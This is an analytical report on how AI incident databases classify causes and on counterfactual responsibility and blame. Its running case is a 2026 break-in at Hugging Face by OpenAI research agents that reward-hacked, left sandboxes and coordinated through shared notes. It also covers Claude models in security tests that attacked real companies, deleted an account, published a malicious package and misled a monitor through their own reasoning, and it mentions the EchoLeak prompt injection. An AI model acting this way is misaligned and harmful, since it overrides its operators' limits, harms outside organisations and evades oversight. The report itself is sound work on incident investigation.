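The CVE programme had no way to record the actions of OpenAI's models. An AI incident database does, because it catalogues events, but explaining an event is harder than recording it. Annotators, who label causes, usually have only news articles and whatever the company has published. They choose labels from a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories with rules for placing cases in them.

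The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three entries. Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) covers technical causes. The AI Harm Taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers who suffered what harm. The third comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks described in earlier research. Outside groups contributed all three and remain responsible for them. In 2025 CSET also published a list of six ways AI leads to harm, drawn from the same database. The entry for the July 2026 break-in has no labels from any of these schemes, so the placements below are this report's judgements.

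### Technical causes: Goals, Methods and Failures

Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed GMF for incidents whose exact causes outsiders seldom know. The annotator answers the easiest question first and uses that answer to narrow down the rest. In their worked example, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's Arabic caption, "good morning", as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

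1. News reports make it clear that the software was translating, so the annotator records the goal "Translation".
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy".
3. The reports mention neural networks, and experts know how such translators work. The annotator adds the methods "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning".
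4. The similar incidents and the experts' knowledge, for example that translators struggle with languages for which little text exists, suggest two causes: "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".

According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, annotators mark each label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. They also attach the passage that supports the label and can explain their choice in a comment.

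Letting annotators mark a cause as only "potential" seems a sensible way to handle thin evidence. They did so for 51% of the labels in the first 41 incidents that experts labelled. They could also list several technical causes for an incident, and listed 3.78 on average. But mistakes can spread because annotators look up earlier incidents. If they wrongly blame limited training data for one translation error, the next annotator will be more likely to blame it again. The labels also cover only the software, so none of those for the Facebook incident mentions the decision to arrest a man because of a machine translation.

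For the July break-in, an annotator might have to create some labels, which GMF allows. "Unsafe Exposure or Access", a known cause in 47 incidents, seems to fit the shared repository that gave agents a route to the internet. The annotator would also list reward hacking, and could have marked both causes "potential" in July and changed them to "known" after OpenAI's report of 26 August. The labels would give a fairly full technical account, but they would not show that OpenAI ran the repository, that JFrog wrote the software, or that on-call staff let the June run continue. Pittaras and McGregor hope to add perspectives from AI governance and human factors.

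### Harm and its link to the AI: CSET's taxonomy

CSET's annotators start from the harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* defines an AI harm as harm, or potential harm, to an entity that is "directly linked to the behavior of an AI system". That is narrower than the OECD's definition of an incident, which also accepts indirect links. The annotator works through the parts of the definition:

- **The victim.** The answer is "yes" if someone could in theory identify a specific victim, even if the annotator can't.
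- **The harm.** Tangible harm is observable, verifiable and definitive. Intangible harm, such as a loss of trust, is not directly observable.
- **The link.** The annotator answers "yes", "no" or, if the connection is unclear, "maybe".

Other fields record the sector the system operated in and whether the harm fell unevenly on particular groups. Two annotators classify each incident independently before peer review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page.

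The July break-in is easy to label under this scheme. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim, an intrusion into its servers is tangible, and the link is a clear "yes" because the breach would not have happened if the agents had stayed in their sandboxes. Checking for this link separates AI harms from events in which an AI system was only present. But the answer would also be "yes" if Artifactory had had no flaws and an engineer had left the network open. The annotator records that the AI's behaviour contributed to the harm, but not the other causes.

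### One main cause: the MIT fields

MIT's causal taxonomy has three fields. On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, the counts in each field add up to 988 incidents, so every incident has exactly one value per field.

| Field | What the annotator decides | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The main cause of the risk | AI 699; human 281; other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal | Unintentional 560; intentional 416; other 12 |
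| Timing | Whether the risk arose before or after end users had the product | After 958; before 22; other 8 |

The entity field is the hardest to fill in for the July break-in. "AI" fits because the agents decided to attack Hugging Face without being told to. "Human" also fits, since its definition includes improper use of AI systems, and OpenAI's staff ran a hacking test without the usual monitors and let it continue after an alert. "Other" covers cases where the main cause is neither human nor AI, or is ambiguous. One of its examples, a risk from the software used to develop language models, resembles the flaws in Artifactory. An annotator who picks "AI" leaves out the staff's decisions and the flawed repository. Picking "human" leaves out the model's cheating, and picking "other" gives the reader almost no information about the cause.

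OpenAI did not name a main cause of the break-in. In its technical report, it gives one explanation based on the models' behaviour and another based mainly on weaknesses in security. OpenAI needed both even with the full logs, so it seems unreasonable to expect an annotator with a few news articles to label the cause with one word.

This matters for accountability because 71% of the incidents are labelled "AI", and an AI system cannot pay damages or repair itself. An engineer studying infrastructure failures would find no category for them and only eight incidents under "other".

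The labels may also depend on the source describing the incident. MIT's researchers designed the field to sort descriptions of risk, so it records which entity a text presents as the main cause. Software assigned the database's labels automatically. The AI Incident Database entry for July includes a Guardian article headlined "AI agent went rogue and hacked startup by itself, OpenAI reveals" and a New York Times article headlined "OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security". A classifier would probably choose "AI" if given only the Guardian article and "human" if given only the New York Times article.

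The cause given in the OECD's automated monitor changed in a similar way. Its entry of 21 July attributes the attack to the AI system's "malfunction". A later entry on the same breach, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), attributes it to "malfunction and unauthorized use". "Unauthorized use" normally suggests that a person used a system without permission, which nobody did here.

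The other two fields are not much easier to label. The agents meant to break in, so the outcome was intentional for them, but OpenAI did not expect it. The research model had no end users, which suggests "before", but GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product. Only 22 of the 988 incidents are labelled "before", probably because outsiders rarely hear about accidents inside AI companies, so the count is a poor measure of how often they happen.

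MIT's scheme also sorts risks by subject, and this sorting works better. One subdomain covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of their designers or users, and its definition mentions reward hacking. Another covers security vulnerabilities in AI systems and their toolchains. Both fit the July incident, so an annotator who could assign only one would have to leave out either the goal conflict or the security vulnerabilities.

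### Six ways in which AI leads to harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts incidents by the mechanism that drove the chain of events from the use of an AI system to the harm. Three of the six mechanisms involve someone who wants to cause harm.

- **Harm by design:** the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as making fake sexual images of real people.
- **Misuse:** a user does harm with a system whose developer did not intend it.
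- **Attack on an AI system:** an attacker makes the system misbehave.
- **AI failure:** the system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output.
- **Failure of human oversight:** the people who are supposed to catch the system's mistakes do not.
- **Integration harm:** the system works as intended but does damage in the setting where people use it.

The last two are the most useful additions, because a search for technical faults would miss much of what went wrong. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat an English test for someone else. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, and the company could declare a result invalid only if two members of staff agreed. They still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas as a result. In Chicago, a system that detects gunfire sent police out about 70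 times a day. Officers then took longer to reach 911 callers, although Hoffmann does not attribute this to any malfunction.

The July break-in was an AI failure in Hoffmann's broad sense. It was arguably also a failure of oversight, because responders saw what the agents were doing in June and let the run continue, although Hoffmann's examples mostly concern people who supervise individual decisions. Integration harm fits less well, but one could say that OpenAI put the model in the wrong setting, since the same model may behave far better with the company's commercial prompts and software. Hoffmann lets several mechanisms apply at once, which avoids the problem with MIT's entity field, but has no separate mechanism for ordinary software flaws or leaked passwords. "Attack on an AI system" does not fit, because here the AI system was the attacker.

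| Scheme | Labels for July 2026 | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Unsafe access; reward hacking | Who owned each part; staff decisions |
| CSET harm taxonomy | Hugging Face; tangible harm; link "yes" | Every cause except the AI's behaviour |
| MIT causal fields | AI; unintentional; before release | Artifactory, leaked credentials, staff decisions |
| Hoffmann's mechanisms | AI failure; failure of oversight | Flaws and credentials that belonged to other companies |

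### What people saw and what caused it

The difficulty arises partly because these schemes mix two kinds of category. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak distinguish them with terms borrowed from biology. "Phenotypical" categories describe what an observer can see, like an organism's visible traits, while "genotypical" categories describe the underlying factors. Turri and Dzombak warn that databases that rely too heavily on what is visible oversimplify and make the underlying factors hard to find.

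They propose recording more observations, in greater detail, so that someone can look for causes later. Their model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than a million confidential reports from pilots, flight attendants and mechanics. A pilot who reports an unexpected loss of altitude does not need to know the cause. If many pilots describe the same conditions carefully, an analyst can look for what their flights had in common.

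The first days after the July break-in show why the order matters. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that on 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model had powered the attack. Its observations were good, because it had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. An annotator who had to name a cause that day would reasonably have guessed at a criminal using an AI agent, and chosen "human", "intentional" and "misuse". Five days later all three labels would have looked wrong, but the observation that automated agents had entered through dataset processing would still have been correct.

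A quieter episode in 2025 shows how a fault in the infrastructure layer can look like a fault in the model. In August and early September, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Some suspected the company of quietly saving money. Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, that three separate bugs in the systems serving the models had overlapped:

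- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to the way the company spread its traffic.
- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the choice of words, so that a question in English could get an answer with Thai or Chinese characters in it.
- A change in the code that selects each word exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips.

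Different users had different symptoms at different times, and Anthropic's routine tests did not show the problem clearly. An annotator with only the complaints could correctly have chosen "AI failure" to describe what users saw, since Hoffmann's definition includes a loss of performance. But anyone who took that label as the cause would have examined the model, when the repairs were made to routing, server settings and a compiler.

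GMF's counts suggest that annotators are often surest about failures that outsiders can observe. The most common "known" failures include "Unsafe Exposure or Access", "Lack of Transparency" and "Misinformation Generation Hazard", which mostly describe how a system looks from outside. The most common "potential" failure is "Limited Dataset", and the list also includes "Underfitting", meaning that a model has learned too little from its data. Someone would have to look inside the developer's systems to confirm either. However, the most common known failure, "Generalization Failure", doesn't fit this pattern, since it refers to poor performance on cases unlike the training data.

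Turri and Dzombak also want longer timelines for AI incidents than for aviation ones, including changes to a system's data and any retraining. The July incident supports this. OpenAI's timeline begins on 8 May, with an agent in training whose spreadsheet task depended on online files it could not reach. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch them. It failed but left a file behind, four days before the first of the notes that became the message board. The AI Incident Database's timeline omits this because it begins in early July.

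### What 499 incidents suggest about users and bystanders

Labels become more useful when researchers can compare hundreds of incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video, drawn from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Two of the researchers practised together on a tenth of the incidents, then each coded the rest separately and resolved every disagreement through discussion. For each incident, they could record up to two harms, up to two groups of victims and as many failures as applied.

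The failures are grouped by the stage at which they arose. An incident can have several failures, so the figures add up to more than 499.

| Stage | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problems with collecting and using data (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer failed to anticipate (6) |
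| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

Sixty percent of the incidents involved a failure in use, and 40 percent involved malicious use, often with deepfakes. Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system, such as a woman whose face somebody put into a pornographic image. Li and colleagues see this as a break in accountability, because users get the benefits while other people bear much of the risk.

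The finding about bystanders is persuasive because news stories usually make clear who the victim was. The finding about use needs more caution. Li and colleagues defined a failure as the technical or user issue that "most proximally contributed" to the harm, meaning the one closest to it. That rule tends to place the failure with the last person in the chain. When somebody makes a pornographic deepfake with a freely available tool, the user is closer to the harm than the developer who released the tool without checking for consent. Li and colleagues recorded a release failure in only nine incidents, although they argue that weak regulation of freely available models makes such abuse easier.

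Their coding does allow for several failures per incident, which is valuable when more than one party could have prevented the harm. For example, when lawyers filed court documents that cited cases a chatbot had invented, the researchers recorded both the chatbot's false statements and the lawyers' failure to check them.

Other researchers have reached different results. Velázquez and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, analysed 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most of the harm fell on the person using the system and most of it was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to differences between generative AI and older systems. That is plausible, but Velázquez and colleagues also used language models to classify their incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method. Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents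 and found AI failure in 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. A policymaker who read only Hoffmann might fund model testing, while one who read only Li and colleagues might fund efforts to teach and police users.

All these figures reflect what journalists covered. Deepfakes of famous people attract coverage, while companies seldom have to disclose problems they find during development. Li and colleagues say that their data are probably unrepresentative and can show correlations but not causes. They also could not examine any system's components, so they could not measure how often the tooling or infrastructure layer was at fault. Hoffmann similarly could not tell in 48 of the 200 incidents whether a user had misused an ordinary model or a developer had built one to do harm, although the law might treat those two people very differently.

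### What 9,705 articles show about responses

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a much larger collection of 9,705 news articles from the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They set out to explain systemic failures, but their taxonomy classifies how people responded to an incident, not what caused it. The language model GPT-5-mini found such responses in 6,893 articles and gave each article up to five labels.

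The researchers started from an MIT list of safety measures compiled from published frameworks. About 40% of the 23,994 labels they assigned did not fit that list, so they added categories for withdrawing or restricting a system, legal action, financial remedies, and "avoidance and denial". The last category is useful for accountability because it records when a company rejects responsibility for an incident or denies that any harm occurred.

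However, the response to an incident is weak evidence of its cause. Popchanovska and colleagues report that Air Canada suspended its chatbot after an incident that cost it $482 in refunds. The airline could have done this whether the fault was in the model, the documents it relied on or the way the company had set it up. The figures count articles, so incidents with more coverage count more. The researchers checked 300 classified articles by hand and found that the share of each category changed by only 1 to 3% when they reworded their instructions. The small change shows that the results are stable, but a model can make the same mistake consistently.

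Still, responses have an advantage over causes because somebody carried them out. After the July break-in, JFrog patched Artifactory, OpenAI shut down its research model and Hugging Face replaced its credentials. Unlike MIT's entity field, a list of those actions identifies the three organisations and the part each could change.

### Several taxonomies, each partly applied

There is a good case for keeping several taxonomies. Paeth and colleagues point out that the CSET and GMF schemes serve different purposes. No single set of categories would suit both a policymaker who wants to know which groups suffer and an engineer who wants to know which methods fail. Readers can also use one scheme to correct another. If CSET's annotator finds a clear link to the AI but GMF's can offer only "potential" causes, readers know that the harm is well established but its explanation is not.

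Nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database. When it held more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels. If the two teams had chosen their incidents independently, only about 54 would have had both (214 × 188 ÷ 750), which is too few for most comparisons. CSET stopped labelling in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents. MIT's set of 988 labelled incidents is the largest, but the database had passed 1,200 incidents by October 2025. A researcher who filters by cause will therefore miss many incidents because nobody labelled them. The *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes one common structure instead of several separate schemes.

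Labelling causes would take a manageable amount of work. Pittaras and McGregor's annotators needed 20 to 30 minutes for an incident when they had to create new labels, and 3 to 5 minutes when the labels already existed. Even at half an hour each, 1,200 incidents would take one person 600 hours, or roughly four months. But their annotators had doctoral-level expertise, and extra hours would not supply the technical details that news reports leave out.

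Automatic labelling is faster than expert labelling. Popchanovska and colleagues instructed their model not to infer anything that an article did not state, which reduces invented details but limits the labels to what the journalist wrote. GMF instead relies on experts to infer what the journalist could not know. Automatic labels therefore seem best suited to observable facts, such as the victim, the kind of harm and the company's response, while experts could focus on the causes of serious or puzzling incidents.

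Databases could require a short set of observations for every incident and let annotators add causes from any taxonomy, each with a date, a source and a confidence level. On 16 July 2026, the entry for the Hugging Face incident could have recorded that automated agents had entered the company's servers through its dataset processing, and left the cause blank. By September, it could have listed reward hacking, the flaws in Artifactory and the decision to let the June run continue as causes, and named the organisation that could have prevented each one.

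## Analysing several causes that were each necessary

If the break-in at Hugging Face required the models' reward hacking, the flaws in Artifactory and the decision to let the June run continue, the facts give no basis for calling one of the three the "root cause". Managers and journalists often want a single root cause anyway, and whoever picks one is usually guided by what they want to fix or whom they want to blame.

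### What it means to cause something

The simplest test counts a factor as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Courts use a version of this test to decide legal causation. The test fails when there were more causes than were needed to produce the harm. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, so under the simple test nobody's vote caused the victory.

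The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that avoids this problem. Under it, a factor is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some other changes to the situation. If five of the eleven voters had chosen the other candidate, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. Any of the eleven votes could be among those six, so each counts as a cause.

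Further conditions keep the definition from counting too many things as causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Under the simple test, Suzy's throw is not a cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, her throw is a cause, because the bottle would have survived if neither of them had thrown. Billy's throw is not a cause, because his rock never hit the bottle and the definition requires the investigator to respect that fact when imagining alternatives. This works only if the investigator has recorded whose rock hit, because both throws count as causes in an account that lists only who threw.

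### A score for each cause

Halpern and Pearl's definition gives a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern add a score, the degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other votes have to change before one vote matters, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter scores 1.

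Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer records. The model issued a destructive command, its tool had permission to run the command, and the network allowed the tool to reach the live database. Changing any one of these would have saved the records, so k is 0 for all three and each scores 1. The scores add up to 3 rather than 1, so they are not shares and can't be used to divide a bill.

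Suppose an intruding agent had two routes into the database, a leaked password and an unpatched flaw, and used both at once when either would have been enough. Cancelling the password alone would not have kept it out. The outcome depends on the password only if the flaw is also patched, so k is 1 and each route scores 1/2. Under the simple test, neither route is a cause, and the people in charge of each could truthfully say that their own repair would have made no difference.

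For an engineer, the useful number is k + 1, the number of repairs, including this one, that must be made together to prevent the outcome. If three failures were all necessary, repairing any one of them is enough, so the team can pick the cheapest repair. If two routes were open, both must be closed. Similarly, in July OpenAI closed one route through Artifactory and its agents came back through another. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the score in design too, since a system tolerates faults well when no single component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome.

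The score depends heavily on how the investigator describes the event. If any one of the 14 Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found would have been enough, each leaked credential scores 1/14, but a single factor called "leaked credentials" scores 1. Better logs can also change the score. If they show that the intruder used only the password, the unpatched flaw scores 0, like Billy's rock, although it needs patching just as urgently.

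The score also doesn't measure how much each person contributed. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. Each load was necessary, so the formula gives both people a score of 1. (The paper gives them 1/2 each, apparently by mistake.) Most people would still hold the one who dumped 900 pounds more responsible.

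This kind of responsibility describes the structure of an event, not anybody's guilt. A volunteer's honest coding error and a manager's deliberate shortcut can both score 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

### Blame depends on what people knew

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define a person's blame for an action as the degree of responsibility the person should have expected it to carry, given what they knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman who fired it has a responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But none of them knew which rifle had the bullet. If each thought all ten rifles were equally likely to have it, each has a blame of 1/10.

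The same calculation works for an engineer who restarts a test after a repair. Suppose the agents then escape through a second hole and do harm they could not have done without the restart. The engineer's responsibility is 1. If she had put the chance of a second hole at 5%, her blame is 0.05. But suppose the agents had left notes for one another, and anyone who read them would have put the chance at 60%. Someone who thinks she should have read the notes will set her blame at 0.6.

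Most of the argument is about that last step. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 based on what he knew. But if the medical literature documents the danger well, a lawyer would argue that he should have known, which would make his blame high. The dispute over OpenAI's restart on 7 July is similar, because the leaders handling the response had not grasped what other staff knew about the agents' message board. The formula cannot determine what the leaders should have known. It also leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for a moral judgement.

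### Four break-ins from one kind of test

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. That review missed some transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, but a model did much of the checking,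 and the earlier search had also seemed thorough.

Irregular, a company that builds security tests, made all the environments. Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without the safeguards of the commercial products.

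| Model | What it did | How it described the target | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outsider's system and read one person's details | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target; in one run, deleted a user's account | Real, but part of the exercise | In the most aggressive run, the company's server stopped responding |
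| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |

Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated, so the open connection scores 1 in every case. Other factors also look necessary. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried seven more times before the session ended. If the command had worked, the break-in would probably not have happened. The research model looked for other targets only after the test environment had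 automatically shut down its assigned one after 24 hours.

Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, wrote that all four incidents had "the same root cause", a misconfiguration by the evaluation partner, Irregular. Identifying a factor that all four incidents shared is reasonable, but treating it as the root cause attributes the incidents entirely to the infrastructure and to Irregular, although Anthropic was responsible for fixing the models' conduct and the faulty command.

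Anthropic changed its account of the incidents over six weeks. On 30 July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) found both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: reasoning that favoured a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. In September Anthropic called the configuration error the "proximate cause" and said it had exposed a second failure, the models' misbehaviour.

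The company had known about the open connection all along, but its view of the models changed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a refinement of the definition that accounts for what is normal, because what people consider normal is well known to affect what they call a cause. Someone who thinks it normal for a model in a hacking test to attack whatever it can reach will name the open connection as the cause, while someone who expects the model to stop at a stranger's server will name the model.

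Neither company knew about the open connection before the July review, so on Chockler and Halpern's measure their blame for it would be low if one counts only what the companies knew, but higher if one counts what they could easily have found out. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It later admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

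### Rerunning an incident with one thing changed

An investigator can come closer to a counterfactual test with an AI model than with a plane crash, which nobody can rerun without the ice on the wings. The investigator goes back to a point in the model's transcript, edits what it saw and lets the model continue. Anthropic did this many times for three of the incidents.

Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation. If this belief explained the attack, evidence against it should have stopped the model. Anthropic added such evidence when the model was about to commit to uploading the malicious package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the server was on the public internet ended uploads by the original route, and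 even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

Opus 4.7 responded to different information. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited reruns. A record showing the company had existed for years barely changed this (67%), since the model already treated the company as real. A banner prohibiting access cut the rate to about 23%, with most of the remaining cases being harmless reading, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. So the missing statement about permission seems to have been a cause of this attack, while doubt about whether the company was real was not.

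In a third experiment, Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model then gave up in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target was down. The lack of an acceptable way to stop was therefore probably also a cause, and it is much easier to fix than the model's character.

These tests produce only rates, whereas the responsibility formula assumes that an investigator knows exactly how each factor affects the outcome. In the longer reruns, a Claude model invented the computers' responses. Each rerun also started partway through, so the model could see its own earlier misconduct and may have continued it. But the alternative is to rely on what the model wrote about its reasons, which misled Anthropic in July. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that basis.

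The causes were also linked. Anthropic tried an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only around 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. An investigator who treated "the model reasoned badly" and "the monitor missed it" as separate failures would overestimate how much protection the monitor added.

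### The decision behind the model's behaviour

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator also has to decide how far back to go. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but found a decision that probably contributed.

Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. One was trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The other was trained without these tasks. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. The company now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later comparison on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

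"Model failure" is an accurate label for what Mythos 5 did, but accountability requires going back one step further, to the choice between two versions, which identifiable people made for reasons they can explain. An analysis could go back further still, for example to the commercial pressure for a model that people like using, but nobody could do much with that answer. A sensible place to stop is the last point where somebody could realistically have decided otherwise.

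Anthropic also tested an explanation of OpenAI's incident by building a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and running its own models in it. None of the eight commercial models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks attacked in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that reward hacking in training was a cause, though a simulation with easy exploits can't show how much reward hacking contributed to the real event.

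### System, contextual and cognitive factors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a more orderly way to look for several causes. It draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators expect a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to one person's mistake. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups and lists the evidence that would help to identify each.

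| Factors | What they include | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, the software around the model | Those instructions, logs of the surrounding software, documentation, records of changes |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information the agent used or lacked | The user's prompts, outside text the agent read, tool versions, permissions and errors |
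| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

The model's reasoning and actions can also help in analysing the other two groups of causes, the system and the context. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to mean only visible flaws in what an agent does, without assuming that it thinks like a person. Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain, after the system and the context have made them likely.

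The groups overlap. For example, a badly designed reward is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues let the analyst use either group or both, whichever best helps find a fix. That is sensible for prevention, but it means different analysts' counts of "system" and "contextual" incidents would not be comparable.

The framework separates two easily confused errors by Mythos 5. The model misread signs that the internet was real, which is an error of understanding. In many reruns, it also went ahead after writing that the target might be real, which is an error of decision. Better evidence would help with the first error, but only changing the model or putting a barrier around it would help with the second.

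The same question arises with EchoLeak, an attack that used a hostile email to extract data from Microsoft's Copilot. Ezell and colleagues point out that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or may have distinguished them but followed the attacker's anyway. The public advisories don't show which happened. To find out, an investigator would need the model's reasoning, the intermediate prompts and a record of what Microsoft changed in the patch.

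Agent logs often contain private data, so Ezell and colleagues recommend putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping complete ones for investigators who ask. Developers would store everything for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation began. If the agent handled something risky, such as a user's money, the period would be longer from the start. Some customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no data, so it may be impossible to investigate their incidents fully.

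The framework has no separate group for supervisors' decisions. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influence. Without similar levels, the decision to let OpenAI's June run continue is hard to classify. Sidhu and colleagues would fill part of this gap by preserving organisational records as well as technical ones, including who approved a change, which safeguards the company had documented and how staff were meant to escalate concerns.

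### What an investigator can reach

Few investigators have access to all this evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that access determines what an investigation can establish. In their example, a financial advice firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have poisoned its training data, corrupted its document store or hidden an instruction in a prompt. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also be the cause.

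The model's developer has full ("white-box") access, including the trained model and its training data, and can test whether poisoned data produced the behaviour. The firm has partial ("grey-box") access to prompts, logs, tool calls and the document store. It can reconstruct events and replay the parts it controls, but it can't look inside the model. An outside regulator may have only "black-box" access to inputs and outputs, and has to probe the system or build a substitute model that imitates it. The regulator's conclusions about the cause of the same incident therefore deserve much less confidence.

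It is hard to show that causes in different layers were each necessary when no single party can test them all. The firm could replay the incident with a stricter check on transactions and find that the check would have stopped it, but it couldn't retrain the model to see whether clean data would have stopped it too. The developer might be able to retrain it, but may not have the firm's documents. Each could honestly report one necessary cause, and a regulator with both reports might wrongly think the reports conflict.

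Evidence also disappears at different speeds. The text in the model's context when it made the decision may be gone within seconds unless someone saves it, while training records can last for years, but investigators often can't get them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a provider can update a model without telling anyone, so an outsider who repeats a prompt a week later may be testing a different model. They list proving which version was running as an unsolved problem. Developers can lose evidence too, as OpenAI did when its researchers lost access to the model mainly responsible for the July break-in.

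### Causes and repairs in cloud services

Engineers who run AI services under time pressure often end an incident without removing its cause. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. They looked more closely at the causes of severe incidents for which engineers had written a detailed analysis. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of these incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code. Engineers often preferred faster fixes, such as going back to an earlier version.

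If a bug does damage only in the new version and under heavy load, returning to the old version or reducing the load will stop the damage as surely as fixing the bug, because the damage required all three. But the first two remedies leave the bug in place, and a database that records causes according to what stopped the damage would put the incident in the wrong category.

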